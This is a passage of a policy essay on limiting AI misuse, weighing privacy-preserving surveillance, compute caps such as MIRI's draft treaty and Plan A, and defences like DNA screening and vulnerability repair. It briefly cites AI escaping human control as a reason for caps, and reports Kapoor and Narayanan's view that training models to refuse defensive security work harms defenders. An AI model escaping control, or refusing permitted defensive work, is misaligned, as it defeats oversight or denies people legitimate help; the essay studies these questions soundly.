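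Protecting people from attacks doesn't always require looking at all their private data. Brewer gives the example of the airport scanner, which lets staff search only the bags that look suspicious. She also cites a method that Aaron Segal, Joan Feigenbaum and Bryan Ford developed for police who want to know which phones were near several crime scenes. Normally, the police would get a list of every phone near each scene. With this method, several agencies each encrypt all the lists in turn, so that the same phone number becomes the same code on every list. They then decrypt only the codes that appear on every list, so everybody else's number stays hidden.

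The same technique could show which users flagged by an AI company had also ordered synthetic DNA, without giving the police either list. It would need a reliable identifier on both lists, such as a verified name, so protecting people's conversations this way would require more identity checks.

An automated check that returns only a yes or no still depends on what the software searches for, and whoever updates the software can add a new target. Encryption can make the targets harder to find out, because a list that the police can't read is usually one that the public can't inspect either. A "yes" about a conversation is also only a suspicion. Most would be false alarms, so somebody eventually has to read what many innocent people wrote. Identity checks have a similar weak point at the start. The European Union's age-verification app sends websites only proof that a user is old enough, but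 according to Kolas, people must first show the app an official document or similar credential. A security consultant claimed to have hacked a public version of the app in under two minutes.

Another design leaves the data with someone other than the watcher. Congress did this with telephone records in 2015, and new arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI let business customers store the records of their own conversations. Officials then can't browse all the data at will. But the public has to trust the holder to refuse improper demands and prevent theft, and legislators can always order the holder to hand over more. When the customer holds the data, the AI company also has to trust that the customer isn't the plotter.

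Logs of who opened which record help mainly against junior staff and do little against a director who orders the search. In 2013 the inspector general of the National Security Agency reported 12 cases over the previous decade in which employees had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance, often to spy on partners or former partners. Some were discovered only because the employee confessed. A log is useful only if an independent person reads it and can punish abuse.

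Legal limits can restrict the director too, but officials can change what a law means without changing its text. The US government collected nearly everyone's telephone records under a law that covered only records "relevant" to an investigation, because a secret court agreed that all of them were. Cheon and colleagues propose writing the limits down in advance. They set out eight criteria, including a serious threat to life or safety and a judgment based on facts or good faith, and treat any later use of the conversation as a separate step that needs its own justification. They would also normally require an identifiable target. That requirement works for a threat against a sheriff's office, but somebody making a pandemic germ has no particular victim, so mass destruction would need an exception, which could cover many other cases if it were badly written.

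Bostrom suggests a system in which several independent parties must all agree before anyone can see a person's data. If five bodies each had a 10 per cent chance of falling under a would-be dictator's control, and these chances were independent, the chance of all five falling would be 1 in 100,000. If one government appoints all five, that chance could be close to 10 per cent. Vetoes would also let some plotters escape. If each body wrongly refused 5 per cent of justified requests, about 23 per cent of justified investigations would be blocked, and the share of plotters caught would fall from 99 per cent to about 77 per cent.

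| Design | What people must trust | Who could change it later |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no checks | The software looks only for what its operator claims | Whoever updates the software |
| Someone else holds the data | The holder resists improper demands and keeps thieves out | Legislators, courts or the holder |
| Logged access | An independent auditor reads the log and can act on it | Whoever appoints the auditor |
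| Legal limits | Officials and judges interpret them honestly | Legislators, or judges who reinterpret them |
| Several approvals | The parties are truly independent | Whoever appoints the parties |

### Nielsen's provably beneficial surveillance

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) asks in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* whether better design could remove the conflict. He proposes looking for "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. He uses "provably" loosely, to cover mathematical proofs where they are possible, for instance about encryption, and very strong practical safeguards elsewhere.

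Nielsen is encouraged by how little harm Apple, Google and even the National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know. He notes that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, no real competition, and few independent parties with different motives sharing the work. Since hardly anyone has tried these safeguards, he expects they could prevent many of the worst abuses, though he doesn't present a detailed design.

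Competition may be the hardest of these safeguards to reconcile with catching plotters. It protected business customers in 2026, when OpenAI's better terms helped push Anthropic to change its rules on keeping conversations. But a plotter will also shop around for the provider that watches least. A single watcher would remove that choice, and Nielsen thinks surveillance naturally tends toward monopoly more than computing does. A monopoly, though, is also the easiest kind of system for one government to capture.

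Proofs are also limited because they apply only to the system they were written for. A later government can replace the software and keep the cameras, the identity records and the legal duty to cooperate. The safeguards most likely to survive a change of government are therefore gaps in the system, such as conversations with no stored record and devices with no monitor. A new regime would need years to fill those gaps, which would give its opponents time to act. The same delay would leave a well-meaning government unprepared for a sudden threat.

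## Capping AI capability instead of watching users

Nobody would need to watch what people do with AI if no AI could help them build a weapon of mass destruction. A capability cap aims to keep such an AI from existing by limiting how capable a whole system may become, rather than trying to remove only its dangerous abilities, as a knowledge ban does. A cap therefore also covers people who run models on their own computers, as long as nobody has yet trained a dangerous one.

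Developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it, so most proposals limit the computing power used for training, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training is also much easier to control than use. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Governments can enforce a limit on training by monitoring large data centres, but this can replace surveillance only if the limit takes effect before a dangerous model exists. After that, they also have to check what small groups of chips are doing, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult. Deleting the model would not remove the need for these checks, because training leaves copies on many chips and no state can yet prove to a rival that it has erased them all.

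### Two proposals for a cap

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, a tenth of the training limit. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the computing used for leading language models grows fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest runs would grow from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP in less than a year and a half. The limit on running a system is roughly the combined full speed of 100,000 H100 chips.

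Aguirre would first have the US government ask companies to stop any training run above the limit. Within about a year, developers would have to register all runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Chip makers would build in controls so that any cluster faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or about 1,000 H100s, needed regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. The governor would track how much the chips computed but would not need access to data or models. The United States, China and other chip-making countries would then set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to raise or lower the limits. Developers of highly capable, general and autonomous systems would be liable for any harm the systems caused, even if the developers had not been careless, and executives could face criminal charges in the worst cases.

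He mainly wants to prevent superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. He concedes that a computing limit is unlikely to prevent weaker systems that could still do acute harm, unless the limit is quite low. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen might well stay under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, wants a much lower limit. Its draft treaty, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that enforces these rules:

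- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must hand over their code and give inspectors supervised access to their data. They may use only approved techniques, and American and Chinese inspectors must both agree to the run in writing.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal, though the coalition can make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.
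- Models that already exist may receive up to 10²³ FLOP of further training.

Developers have already exceeded these limits. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

Owners of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have 120 days to put them in declared facilities. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the owner had described it honestly. They would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Smaller groups of chips could stay outside the system, because 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Countries that broke the rules would first face diplomatic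 pressure and sanctions. As a last resort, other members could sabotage or bomb their data centres.

### Whom a cap has to watch

A cap also requires surveillance, but of far fewer people. Most of the estimates below come from Scher and colleagues.

| Who | Rough number | What a state would check |
|---|---|---|
| Leading makers of AI chips and of the machines and memory they need | A handful | Where every new chip goes |
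| Owners of more than 16 H100s | Probably thousands | Where the chips are and whether they are training a model |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 | What they work on and for whom |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 | The same, if states extend the checks |
| Employees of the main chip companies | 1 million | Usually nothing, because states can monitor the companies |
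| AI users | Over a billion | Nothing under a cap; their requests under pervasive surveillance |

There are about 200,000 AI users for each researcher at a leading company. But under a cap, the researchers would have much less privacy than users do now. American and Chinese officials would interview them about their work, track their job changes and place auditors in some organisations. Countries would punish forbidden research and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Most people would probably find an interview by foreign officials more intrusive than an automated check of their chatbot requests.

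Scott Alexander thinks critics exaggerate how oppressive chip controls would be. His Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project for a US-China deal to slow AI down. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Eventually, either country could halt the chips remotely. Alexander compares this to the rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Their makers and pharmacies also have to register and accept inspections, which annoys doctors and patients but has not produced a police state. He expects chips to go from about as regulated as the average American industry to more regulated than 95 per cent of industries.

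Plan A would even give ordinary users more privacy in one respect, because it calls for zero data retention in consumer AI. But it would slowly raise the limit on capability, so the permitted models could eventually become dangerous if misused, and companies might then want to keep conversations again. Plan A would also ban training new open-weight models after 2030. Alexander accepts that this is a real loss of freedom, though he points out that nobody would search people's computers for old models.

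The strongest objection from his readers, in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, is about home hardware. One reader who runs old servers at home worries about having to register them, or about chips with built-in locks that control what their owner may compute. This reader could accept controls on machines too powerful to run from a household outlet, but not a fixed limit that ordinary computers will eventually exceed. Others doubt that regulators could separate AI chips from others, since graphics and AI rely on much the same mathematics. They expect manufacturers to design chips just below any limit, and regulators to respond by restricting more chips.

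As defenders of a cap point out, AI chips are for now specialised and easy to recognise, and home computers are far too slow to train a leading model. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and draw around 11 kilowatts, several times what a household outlet can supply. But Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. If that continued, computing power that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $9,000 in 2035. A fixed limit could then apply to an enthusiast's home computer.

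Plan A addresses part of this problem. If consumer hardware production were on course to roughly double from its current level, governments could limit sales through tradable permits or require chips that cannot train AI. Alexander expects that doubling only in the mid-2030s unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. He also cites the plan's estimate that training one leading model today would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. That is reassuring for now, but the share will fall as training methods improve.

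### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

Developers need less computing power every year to reach the same level of ability, because they find better algorithms and training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about a tenfold reduction a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about sixfold, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates sixtyfold.

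Suppose that with today's methods it would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model that could guide a novice through making a pandemic germ. Aguirre's limit would already allow this model. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ would forbid it at first, but only until the computing required had fallen a thousandfold:

**Years until the limit fails = log(computing needed now ÷ limit) ÷ log(yearly improvement)**

At Epoch AI's rate, that is log(1,000) ÷ log(10), or three years. The last column below shows when the model would need only 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s outside the inspection system could do in about a week.

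| Yearly fall in computing needed | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Years until 10²² FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 | 17 |
| 10 times (best guess) | 3 | 5 |
| 50 times | 1.8 | 2.9 |

To keep the same model out of reach for longer, governments would have to lower the limit as fast as training improved. If training became ten times more efficient each year, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to start falling after three years and reach 10²¹ after six. A single H100 can do that much computing in about 12 days, so inspectors would have to find individual chips and, a few years later, check gaming computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they consider such monitoring morally undesirable. A fixed limit therefore only postpones the choice between accepting the risk and monitoring private computers.

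The draft treaty aims to stop the improvements by restricting research that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train, let developers spread training across scattered machines, or produce better AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. Plan A would do nearly the opposite by making companies publish the research behind their models. This is meant to keep any single company or country from getting too far ahead, but it would also help people with less computing power catch up.

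MIRI's research restrictions amount to a new ban on knowledge of how to build AI. Scher and colleagues cite the US secrecy rules for nuclear weapon design and the old export controls on cryptography as precedents, but they acknowledge that a precedent shows only that governments can adopt a measure, not that it will work. The cryptography controls, for example, failed once programmers began sharing code.

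Banning AI research could work better than those controls did, because relatively few people do the most important work and many of their ideas need testing on large numbers of chips. But a small group looking for an entirely different way to build AI might need only ordinary computers. Barnett adds that restrictions on human researchers would be much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

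A cap on computing might also slow algorithmic progress without any ban on research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with a model's computing budget. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If most future improvements also help mainly at large scale, developers under a cap would gain less from them. Epoch AI finds this plausible but notes that the paper's experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, while its conclusions extend to 10²³. Developers also save computing by training small models on the answers of larger ones, but under a cap they would have no new, larger models to use. The tenfold rate may therefore be too fast under a cap, but nobody has measured how much slower progress would be.

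### The models people already have

A cap on training does nothing about open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using these models. Their limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training is meant only to prevent large modifications.

Small modifications can be dangerous too. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models on up to 305 million tokens of biology text. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, this takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the amount that would require permission under the draft treaty. Even for a model with 100 billion parameters, the same training would use less than 2 per cent of the treaty's threshold. Users can also get better results from an old model without training it, by writing better prompts or letting it reason for longer.

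In the earlier formula, then, a cap imposed today would at best hold *s*, the chance that an unhindered attempt succeeds, near its present level rather than return it to its level before AI. Whether society could then do without surveillance depends on how much today's models already help attackers. If they still make too many mistakes to get a novice through months of laboratory work, a cap could preserve that barrier. It would come too late to remove any hacking ability that open-weight models already have, but software developers could fix the flaws these models find without having to keep up with ever stronger models.

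### What a cap gives up

A cap blocks useful abilities along with dangerous ones. It is much narrower than the general halt to technology that Bostrom rejects, but it would limit one of the most widely useful technologies, potentially for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would sacrifice useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead.

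Exceptions for specialised systems would preserve some of the benefits. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein shapes at an expert level but cannot plan an attack or explain laboratory work to a beginner. Aguirre thinks such tools could provide most of what people want from AI. This is uncertain, because much of the appeal of general AI is that one system can read the literature, write the software and suggest the next experiment. People would also find it harder to develop unexpected uses if they had to ask for an exception first.

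The medical advances lost under a cap could be enough to cancel its benefit. On the scale used earlier for surveillance, cutting the chance of devastation by one percentage point over a century saves about 120,000 lives a year on average. About 60 million people die each year, so the benefit would disappear if more capable AI would have prevented one death in 500. If the cap cut the risk by ten points, the AI would have to prevent one death in 50 to cancel the benefit. This comparison leaves out the danger that AI itself escapes human control, which is the main reason Aguirre and MIRI want a cap. People who take that danger seriously can justify giving up much more than the risk of misuse alone would justify.

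A cap would deny stronger models to attackers and to the people trying to stop them. If better AI would help defenders more than attackers, freezing progress makes everyone less safe. Scher and colleagues, however, expect at least one future weapon to be too hard to defend against, and give biological weapons as their example. Generals would object for a different reason, because a country that obeyed the cap could lose its military advantage to one that did not.

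### Why states might cheat

The more countries obey a cap, the more a country can gain by secretly building a stronger AI. Each government may also suspect the others of doing so and start its own secret programme in case they are. Military data centres are especially hard to check because governments may not want foreign inspectors inside them. Barnett notes that a country could comply fully and still be unable to prove it.

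Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. On their assumptions about chip speed, 1,000 hidden H100s could reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, but would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶. Inspections could therefore stop a secret attempt to match today's largest models much more reliably than they could enforce that limit. Better algorithms would gradually remove this protection too. Scher and colleagues also estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025, despite American export controls.

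The START treaty of 1991 is a precedent for intrusive inspections between rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other, but they agreed to inspect each other's nuclear sites. However, missiles are harder to copy than software, and one side could hide a few without gaining a decisive advantage, whereas someone who stole or secretly trained a much more capable AI might gain one.

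The two powers also might not want a deal at the same time. In the discussion of *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a defender of Plan A argues that the country falling behind generally has more reason to want one. The leader would have to give up an advantage. Both would be more likely to agree if they feared losing control of AI more than losing the race, as MIRI hopes they will.

### The moves of 2026 towards slower development

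Calls to slow AI down became much more prominent in 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

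Amodei made more detailed proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants a law that requires risk assessments and outside testing, places evaluators inside AI companies and lets the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but under his proposals companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

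He announced in the same essay that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security and alignment (how well a model's goals match what its developers intend). As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on making AI more capable. It has paused the general release of new leading models until its filters against misuse improve.

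All of these are delays. A cap would set a level of capability or computing power that developers may not exceed, however long they wait. Once the six weeks or 90 days were over, Anthropic could train a model as powerful as its data centres allow. The government's power to block training comes closest to a cap, and would become one if officials refused every run above a fixed limit. But Amodei intends that power for risky models, and a company that passed the tests could keep building stronger ones.

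A delay by one company also achieves little if its competitors continue. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. In the earlier invented example, where unrestricted AI help leads to one successful attack a year, a three-day delay would prevent less than a hundredth of an attack on average. A law binding every American developer could gain more time, but how much would still depend on what Chinese developers did.

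The pause on general releases is the measure most directly aimed at misuse, and it relies on provider monitoring. The pause gives Anthropic time to get better at detecting and blocking dangerous requests, and the company intends to release more capable models to the public once it has. A cap on capability would make such filters less necessary.

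## Accepting the risk and strengthening defences

The World Health Organization estimates that road traffic kills about 1.2 million people a year, yet no country has banned cars or had police watch every driver. A society could likewise accept some risk from AI instead of capping its capability or watching everyone who uses it. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is about 1.2 billion deaths. If AI misuse had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing that many deaths each year, it would kill as many people on average as the roads do.

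People who accept the risk can tolerate the danger in exchange for freedom and progress, or they can let anyone use capable AI but work to make attacks harder to complete and less deadly.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for the second form in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think AI will change society as electricity and the internet did, over decades and under human control. They also offer an argument that supports simple tolerance. A liberal democracy, they say, should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They count estimates of catastrophic AI risk among these beliefs because forecasters have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model to work from.

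But an engineered pandemic would also kill people who never agreed to take the risk, including many who had never used AI. Deciding whose freedom to limit requires an estimate of how large the danger is, as well as respect for freedom, and Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such estimates.

### How many people want mass death

Very few people have tried to kill without limit. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, discuss groups that wanted to destroy humanity or civilization. Such groups have done far less harm than they wanted to. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo hoped to start an apocalyptic war, but its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin killed 13 people. RISE, an American environmental group of the 1970s, wanted to wipe out humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small revolutionary elite.

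Nobody seems to have counted the people who would kill everyone if they could. The closest evidence is a University of Maryland database of mostly ideological plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, reports 593 cases from 1990 to 2024, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. Only 28 of those used a biological agent, and since 2011 the agent has always been a toxin, which does not spread from person to person. All the attacks together killed at least 546 people. At least 43 per cent took place during insurgencies, where the attackers presumably wanted to win a war rather than kill everyone.

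Twenty-eight biological attempts in 35 years is less than one a year, whereas the invented example used so far has 100 a year. At the historical rate, if 1 per cent of attempts caused a catastrophe, there would be one about every 125 years, even without monitoring.

This is reassuring, but the record shows how many people tried when success was very unlikely. Some plotters who might have preferred a plague chose something easier. Binder found 32 plots that the plotters abandoned, and at least 12 of these led to a plot with conventional weapons. An AI that solved their technical problems might have kept some of these plotters going. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but the anthrax its members sprayed from a Tokyo building in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain, a mistake that a competent adviser would have pointed out.

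Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people want to exterminate humanity. They are reassured that doing so would be much harder for one person than for a group, and that few ideologies could unite a group around that goal. AI would weaken this protection if it could do the work that would otherwise need a group.

Besides knowledge, attackers need materials and equipment, and they have to carry out the laboratory work, which about 94 per cent of the novices in the trial described earlier failed to finish. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about bioweapons is already online and the same controls on materials work whether or not the attacker used AI. They are probably right about which defences work, but AI may require those defences to be stronger. If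 AI made an attempt ten times as likely to succeed, other defences would have to stop nine-tenths of the attempts that would otherwise succeed to restore the old level of risk.

### Why a few attackers may still be too many

Bostrom answers that reducing the number of would-be attackers does little good when a single success is enough. In the invented example, halving the number of attackers would still leave one successful attack every two years, and the chance of a century without one would be practically zero. Even with a hundredth of the original number of attackers, the chance of at least one successful attack in a century would be 63 per cent.

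His answer is weaker if would-be attackers are already rare. At the historical rate of biological attempts, with the same 1 per cent chance of success, the risk of at least one catastrophe in a century is about 55 per cent. Halving the number of attempts would cut it to about 33 per cent, a large improvement. So the disagreement is largely about how many people would try if success became easy, which we can't infer from past attacks because success has never been easy.

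### Antidotes and recipes for ruin

Tabarrok, whose reply to Bostrom also attacks global surveillance, accepts the metaphor of an urn of inventions but argues that a ball's colour can depend on which others people have already drawn. A deadly virus is a black ball in a world without vaccines, but perhaps not in one that can make a cheap vaccine quickly.

In Tabarrok's simplest case, the urn contains one black ball and one white ball that is its antidote. Drawing them one at a time gives an even chance of getting the black ball first, while drawing both at once always provides the antidote in time. He concludes that many people inventing things at once can be safer than a few doing so slowly. If the black ball does come first, faster progress also shortens the dangerous wait for the antidote.

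An antidote has to reach people before it protects them, though. An attacker needs to release a virus only once, while a vaccine has to reach billions. Suppose it takes six years to invent an antidote to a new weapon and four to distribute it. Doubling the speed of research would cut the total only from ten years to seven. At one attack a year, people would still suffer seven attacks before they were protected.

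Tabarrok replies that an antidote must be cheap and powerful enough to counter the weapon if both appear together. This requirement makes his model consistent but also makes it harder to believe that every black ball has an antidote. For Bostrom's easy nukes, he suggests explosion-resistant buildings and using nuclear energy to power vehicles so that people can live far apart. Rebuilding the world's cities that way would take much longer than making a bomb from glass and metal.

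Nielsen calls the optimistic view the *Friendly World Hypothesis*: humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even without stronger policing or global governance. He places it at the opposite end of a range from Bostrom's hypothesis. For him, the main question is whether "recipes for ruin" exist, meaning simple instructions for causing a catastrophe at low cost. People who tolerate the danger without strengthening defences are betting that such recipes don't exist or that nobody will find one.

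Nielsen implicitly believed in a friendly world for most of his life but now has doubts, because a dangerous world can look safe to the people in it. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide smothers most fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so a chemist who made a little oxygen and a strong enough spark could set the sands alight over a vast area. Nielsen has not checked the chemistry in detail, but the example shows why a long record of safety is weak evidence that future discoveries will be safe.

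He also points out that recipes for ruin depend on more than the laws of physics. For instance, whether a germ can cause a pandemic depends on how well people's immune systems can respond. A society can therefore make its own world friendlier.

### Adapting before an ability spreads

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, call this approach *adaptation*: reducing the harm from an AI ability without changing the ability itself or who has it. They compare it to adapting to climate change, as opposed to cutting emissions. Harm from AI follows a chain. Someone develops an ability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Knowledge bans and capability caps act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the rest, in three ways:

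- *Avoidance* makes dangerous use harder or more costly. For terrorists planning to hack a power grid, this could mean better detection of intruders and agreements between countries to prosecute them.
- *Defence* makes the attack less likely to do its initial damage, for example by using AI to find and repair flaws in the grid's software.
- *Remedy* limits what happens next. Hospitals can install backup power, and cities can practise restarting the grid.

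In the earlier formula, avoidance lowers the number of attempts or their chance of success, and defence lowers the chance of success. Remedy changes neither, but lowers the damage from a successful attack. Adaptation still requires some monitoring, since detecting intruders requires watching computer networks. But a power company that watches its own network learns much less about the public than a government that reads everyone's conversations with AI.

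Bernardi and colleagues want societies to keep identifying risks, choosing responses and checking whether they worked. They warn that this can take too long. Societies took decades to act on the harms of smoking after they were well known, and some damage from AI could become permanent if a problem went unchecked even briefly.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between when people can see a dangerous ability coming and when it becomes widely available an *adaptation buffer*. Governments can lengthen this buffer by forecasting abilities earlier or temporarily delaying their spread. She argues that trying to prevent their spread forever would become more and more invasive, for the same reason that a fixed cap on computing power would.

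Toner's approach still relies on knowledge bans, but only to gain time. Anthropic's pause on releasing new models could serve this purpose if software companies and governments used it to prepare. She doubts that the approach would work if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years. It could also fail if someone found a way to greatly improve the hacking abilities of models that people had already downloaded.

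Both failures look more plausible now that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. An early forecast could make the buffer longer than that, but few governments can pass a law in six months, and replacing the computers in every hospital would take even longer.

### Defences against biological attacks

Companies that make DNA to order can refuse to supply someone planning an attack. They compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who is buying. This screening involves monitoring one industry's customers instead of every AI user, and it resembles the European rules that require shops to report suspicious purchases of chemicals used to make explosives.

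The US government published voluntary guidance on screening in 2010. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to rules for buyers with federal research funding, but President Trump revoked the order in 2025 and later told officials to revise or replace the rules. The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) reports that Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced a bill on January 29, 2026, that would direct the Commerce Department to require screening of both orders and customers. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, is leading the bill with him. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026), which supports the bill, says many leading American biotechnology firms already meet such standards.

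A legal requirement to screen orders would still make a difference, because if only companies with 90 per cent of the market do so, an informed plotter will buy from one of the others. For the same reason, an American law would leave a gap if foreign companies could ship unscreened DNA.

Even universal screening has limits. The findings in the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* call it a short-term "stopgap" and note that people are getting better at designing new genetic sequences. Screening against a list of known dangers may miss a new one. A plotter could also split an order between companies or make the DNA on a laboratory machine. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) endorses the bill but also describes screening as a near-term measure.

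AI could help here by predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a follow-up essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan also suggest having trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in the controls before an attacker does.

If an attacker gets past these controls, early detection can still limit deaths. If infections double every three days, noticing the outbreak at 1,000 infections instead of 100,000 would give about 20 more days to respond. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage or patients' samples. But the warning is useful only if governments act on it, and a disease that spreads for weeks before anyone feels ill would be harder to notice.

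Protective equipment is especially valuable because it can work without anyone having identified the germ. A well-fitted respirator filters out airborne particles whether they carry influenza or a new germ. By contrast, the first widely tested Covid vaccines became available about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. Toner suggests stockpiling equipment and working on vaccines and drugs that protect against many germs. Stockpiles could keep nurses, power workers and food suppliers at work while others stayed at home, though they would not help people who caught the disease before anyone noticed it.

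These defences can stop more attacks together than any one of them could alone. If DNA screening stopped 90 per cent of otherwise successful attacks and another control independently stopped 90 per cent of the rest, only one in a hundred would still succeed. That is as good as a monitoring system that catches 99 per cent of plotters. In practice, the controls would not be independent, because a plotter skilled enough to evade one would be more likely to evade the other.

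### Defences against hacking

Defenders have some natural advantages in cybersecurity. They can examine their own systems more closely than an outsider can, and repair a flaw before an attacker finds it. Kapoor and Narayanan note that automated tools have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download many of these tools, and they became a standard part of defence. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was less reassuring, since 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

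AI can add to these advantages. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Google, which built language models into its tools for testing open-source software and found possible flaws more effectively than with older methods. They expect such advances to favour defenders over attackers. They also warn that training models to refuse this kind of work would deprive defenders of this help, while determined attackers could train their own.

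Finding a flaw helps defenders only if somebody repairs it. Suppose maintainers can repair 100 flaws a month, and AI raises the number found each month from 100 to 200. After a year, 1,200 known flaws would be waiting for repair, and attackers with similar tools could find many of them too. More money for maintainers, or AI systems that write and test repairs, would then help more than another tool for finding flaws.

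A repair also protects only those who install it. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then look for computers that still have it. This puts schools, hospitals and small public agencies at particular risk, because they often lack the staff to update everything quickly.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI might again give attackers a temporary advantage. They want experts to use AI to test defences, and they want rewards for reporting flaws to cover more than technology companies' products. They consider Anthropic's Project Glasswing and a similar grant programme at OpenAI important but not enough.

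### When acceptance is reasonable

Accepting the risk makes most sense when one attack can do only limited harm, smaller attacks give warning of larger ones, and defences improve faster than attacks. Hacking meets these conditions better than biological attacks do.

| Condition | Hacking | Engineered germs |
|---|---|---|
| One attack does limited harm | Usually, though a long power failure could kill many people | Not reliably, because a contagious germ spreads by itself |
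| Smaller attacks give warning | Yes, attacks happen every day | Rarely, and the first serious attack could be the worst |
| Defences improve faster than attacks | Uncertain, because repairs may not keep up with discoveries | Uncertain, because AI may spread dangerous skills faster than governments prepare |

If one attack could end civilization, defences would have to be good enough beforehand, because the harm would not be limited and nobody could learn from the attack afterwards. Suppose the chance of such an attack is 1 per cent a year. If that risk stays constant, the chance of at least one attack within a century is 63 per cent. If better defences halve the yearly risk every ten years, the chance that one ever happens falls to about 13 per cent, which is much lower but still a terrible risk to take with everyone's life. To keep that chance below 1 per cent with the same rate of improvement,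 the yearly risk would have to start below about 0.07 per cent.

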